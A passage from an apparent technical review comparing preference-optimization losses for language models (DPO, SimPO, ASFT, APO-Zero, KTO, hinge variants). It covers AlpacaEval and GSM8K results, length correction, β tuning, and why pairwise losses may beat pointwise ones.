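Llama's answers were 17% longer with the SimNPO penalty than with SimPO. Correcting for length reduces the SimNPO model's lead over SimPO from 9.9 points to 2.3, and some of the remaining lead may come from length because the correction is imperfect. With the unlikelihood penalty, the model scored slightly lower than with plain DPO, but the difference is too small to show that the penalty did harm.

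Sun ranked the settings by the same AlpacaEval scores, and the fifth-best setting on Llama scored below SimPO. The Gemma result is more reliable because all five top settings scored at least 76.84%, about two points or more above AlphaDPO.

RePO, a simpler loss that uses only the original pairs, may do as well on Llama. Wu and colleagues reported 46.7% for it in an experiment where their DPO and SimPO scores were close to Sun's. On Gemma, they reported 73.6% for RePO, well below Sun's 78.22%.

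The experiments don't show how much the gate contributes. Sun tried four ways of setting the penalty's weight when M is negative. They scored between 44.17% and 46.35%, and a constant weight scored 45.16%. All four turn the penalty off when M is positive. Without a run in which the penalty is always on, we can't tell whether the gate protects good greedy answers or merely reduces total penalisation. Sun leaves open how to recognise a greedy answer worth keeping.

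### Pairwise and binary losses with equal tuning

Xu and colleagues compared binary and pairwise losses using one model, one benchmark and their own method. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested eight losses with the same starting models and data and a similar search over settings, usually trying at least six values of β and several learning rates.

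Four of the losses (DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. IPO pulls that difference towards a fixed target, and ORPO compares the responses' log-odds. The other four are pointwise and push each response's score up or down separately, as a binary loss does.

One pointwise loss, ASFT, is almost the original unlikelihood method. Let q be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. ASFT minimises

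−log q(y_w) − log(1 − q(y_l))

which is ordinary likelihood training on the preferred response plus an unlikelihood penalty on the dispreferred one. The geometric mean keeps the penalty from vanishing on long responses.

Another, APO-Zero, minimises −σ(β log r_w) + σ(β log r_l), where r_w and r_l are the ratios of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the preferred and dispreferred responses. Apart from a constant, this is the KTO loss with its reference point fixed at zero and equal weights on good and bad examples.

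The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the best setting of each loss, and the average of the three best settings for the larger model. Gorbatovski and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on demonstrations, which gave win rates of 5.0% and 10.3% respectively. They then trained both models on UltraFeedback pairs.

| Loss | Type | 3B, best | 8B, best | 8B, average of best three |
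|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, this split would occur by chance one time in 70. The same split appeared on Arena-Hard and with Mistral 7B. The four pairwise losses were within 1.5 points of each other.

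The best settings were again picked by benchmark score, but this was true for every loss, and the averages of the best three settings show the same split. Cal-DPO's pointwise label is debatable because the loss contains a pairwise term like DPO's. It counts as pointwise here because it also pulls each response's log-ratio towards its own target.

The type of loss mattered much less elsewhere. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap between types was only half a point on AlpacaEval. When the same model summarised Reddit posts, every preference loss won over 90% of comparisons except ASFT, which won 87.2%.

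ASFT's 20.8% also flatters the original unlikelihood penalty. To give every method a β, Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied the log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)], by β inside a sigmoid:

−log σ(β log[q(y_w)/(1 − q(y_w))]) − log σ(−β log[q(y_l)/(1 − q(y_l))])

Setting β = 1 gives the formula above. The best value for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.1, which raised its win rate by 8.3 points over β = 1. With β = 1, the model therefore scored about 12.5%, only slightly above the 10.3% of the model it started from.

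The gradients suggest why. When both responses have the same q, the penalty on the dispreferred response y_l is [q/(1 − q)]^β times as strong as the push towards the preferred response y_w. At q = 0.25 and β = 1, the penalty is a third as strong, and it weakens further as y_l becomes less likely, so training turns into plain imitation of y_w. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.9 times as strong as the push, so the two stay nearly balanced.

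DPO also benefited from tuning. Its best β was 0.003 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.01 for the smaller one, far below the usual 0.1. A new method that beats DPO at β = 0.1 may only be beating a poorly tuned baseline. This could help explain why KTO with a fixed reference point beat DPO on AlpacaEval in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, while the very similar APO-Zero lost to DPO here. The two groups also used different models, and Ethayarajh and colleagues reported raw win rates.

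### Why comparing responses might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to differences between prompts. Some prompts have responses that are all fairly likely, and others have responses that are all unlikely. Adding the same amount to the scores of both responses leaves their difference unchanged, so a pairwise loss has no gradient in that direction. A pointwise loss usually has one. If both scores in the original ASFT loss rise together by a small amount, the loss changes at the rate

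q(y_w) + q(y_l) − 1

With q(y_w) = 0.2 and q(y_l) = 0.1, the rate is −0.7, so training favours making both responses more likely, even though the model already ranks them correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this uses capacity the model needs for pairs it still ranks wrongly. A large model on an easy task has capacity to spare, and a small model on a hard task does badly with either kind of loss, so the two kinds should perform differently only between these extremes.

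They tested this idea with tiny networks that scored artificial responses. In one version of the data, they added 0.9 to the score of every response to half the prompts. Pairwise and pointwise losses reached the same accuracy without this shift. With the shift, networks with three hidden units were more accurate under pairwise losses, while those with one unit or more than four showed no clear difference.

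This reproduces the pattern in the language models, but an explanation that predicts a gap only at intermediate difficulty is hard to refute unless one can measure difficulty beforehand. Better evidence comes from the trained 8-billion-parameter models, where the pointwise losses had removed more of the variation between prompts from the models' scores, as the explanation predicts. The results for the 3-billion-parameter models were mixed.

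Binary Cringe also penalises a dispreferred response regardless of how likely the preferred one is, and its deficit of six to seven points on AlpacaFarm is consistent with the gap here. But none of the eight losses is a Cringe loss, so this supports the gate only indirectly.

### Hard cutoffs and twenty versions of DPO

Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, trained Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct and compared its answers on AlpacaEval with Davinci003's. Replacing DPO's smooth loss with a hinge, which has a hard cutoff, changed the raw win rate from 34.4% to 34.6% and the length-controlled win rate from 15.0% to 16.4%. Using a hinge in APO-Zero raised the raw rate from 34.0% to 36.0% and the length-controlled rate from 15.7% to 17.1%.

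Yao and colleagues conclude that the hinge is better, but they report a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for each raw win rate, which is as large as most of these gains. The model had a length-controlled win rate of 16.4% before any preference training, so DPO slightly lowered it.

With β = 0.1, log-ratios rarely reached the margin, so the cutoff rarely applied and most responses stayed in the part of the hinge loss with a constant nonzero slope. With β of 1 or more, the cutoff removed much of the training signal after a few iterations, and the model stopped improving.

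Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran a much larger comparison on GSM8K. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 20 versions of DPO, including a hinge loss and KTO, using five random seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. After correction for multiple comparisons, no version was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

This rules out large improvements but not small ones. DPO's results varied by 2.3 points from seed to seed, and ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not significant. By a rough calculation, a version as consistent across seeds as ORPO would have needed a lead of about six points to be significant, which is more than almost any change of loss achieved on AlpacaEval.

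SimPO may have done poorly because of its settings. Li kept the training conditions the same for every loss and lists a single β of 0.1, which suits DPO's summed log-probabilities. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and usually needs a β of 1 or more. If SimPO ran with a β of 0.1 and the listed target of 0.5, it would have weighted pairs almost equally, with the weight falling only from 0.65 to 0.60 as the average margin rose from −1 to +1.

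Model size also changed the ranking. In a separate comparison, KTO scored 51.2% and DPO 49.1% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but with the 7-billion-parameter model DPO scored 83.9% and KTO 80.2%. SimPO rose from last place to first, with 85.8%. Formatting explains part of this reversal, because the test accepts only answers in a set form. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's answers followed that form especially well, while the SFT model lost 3.9 points on answers that a more lenient program marked as correct.
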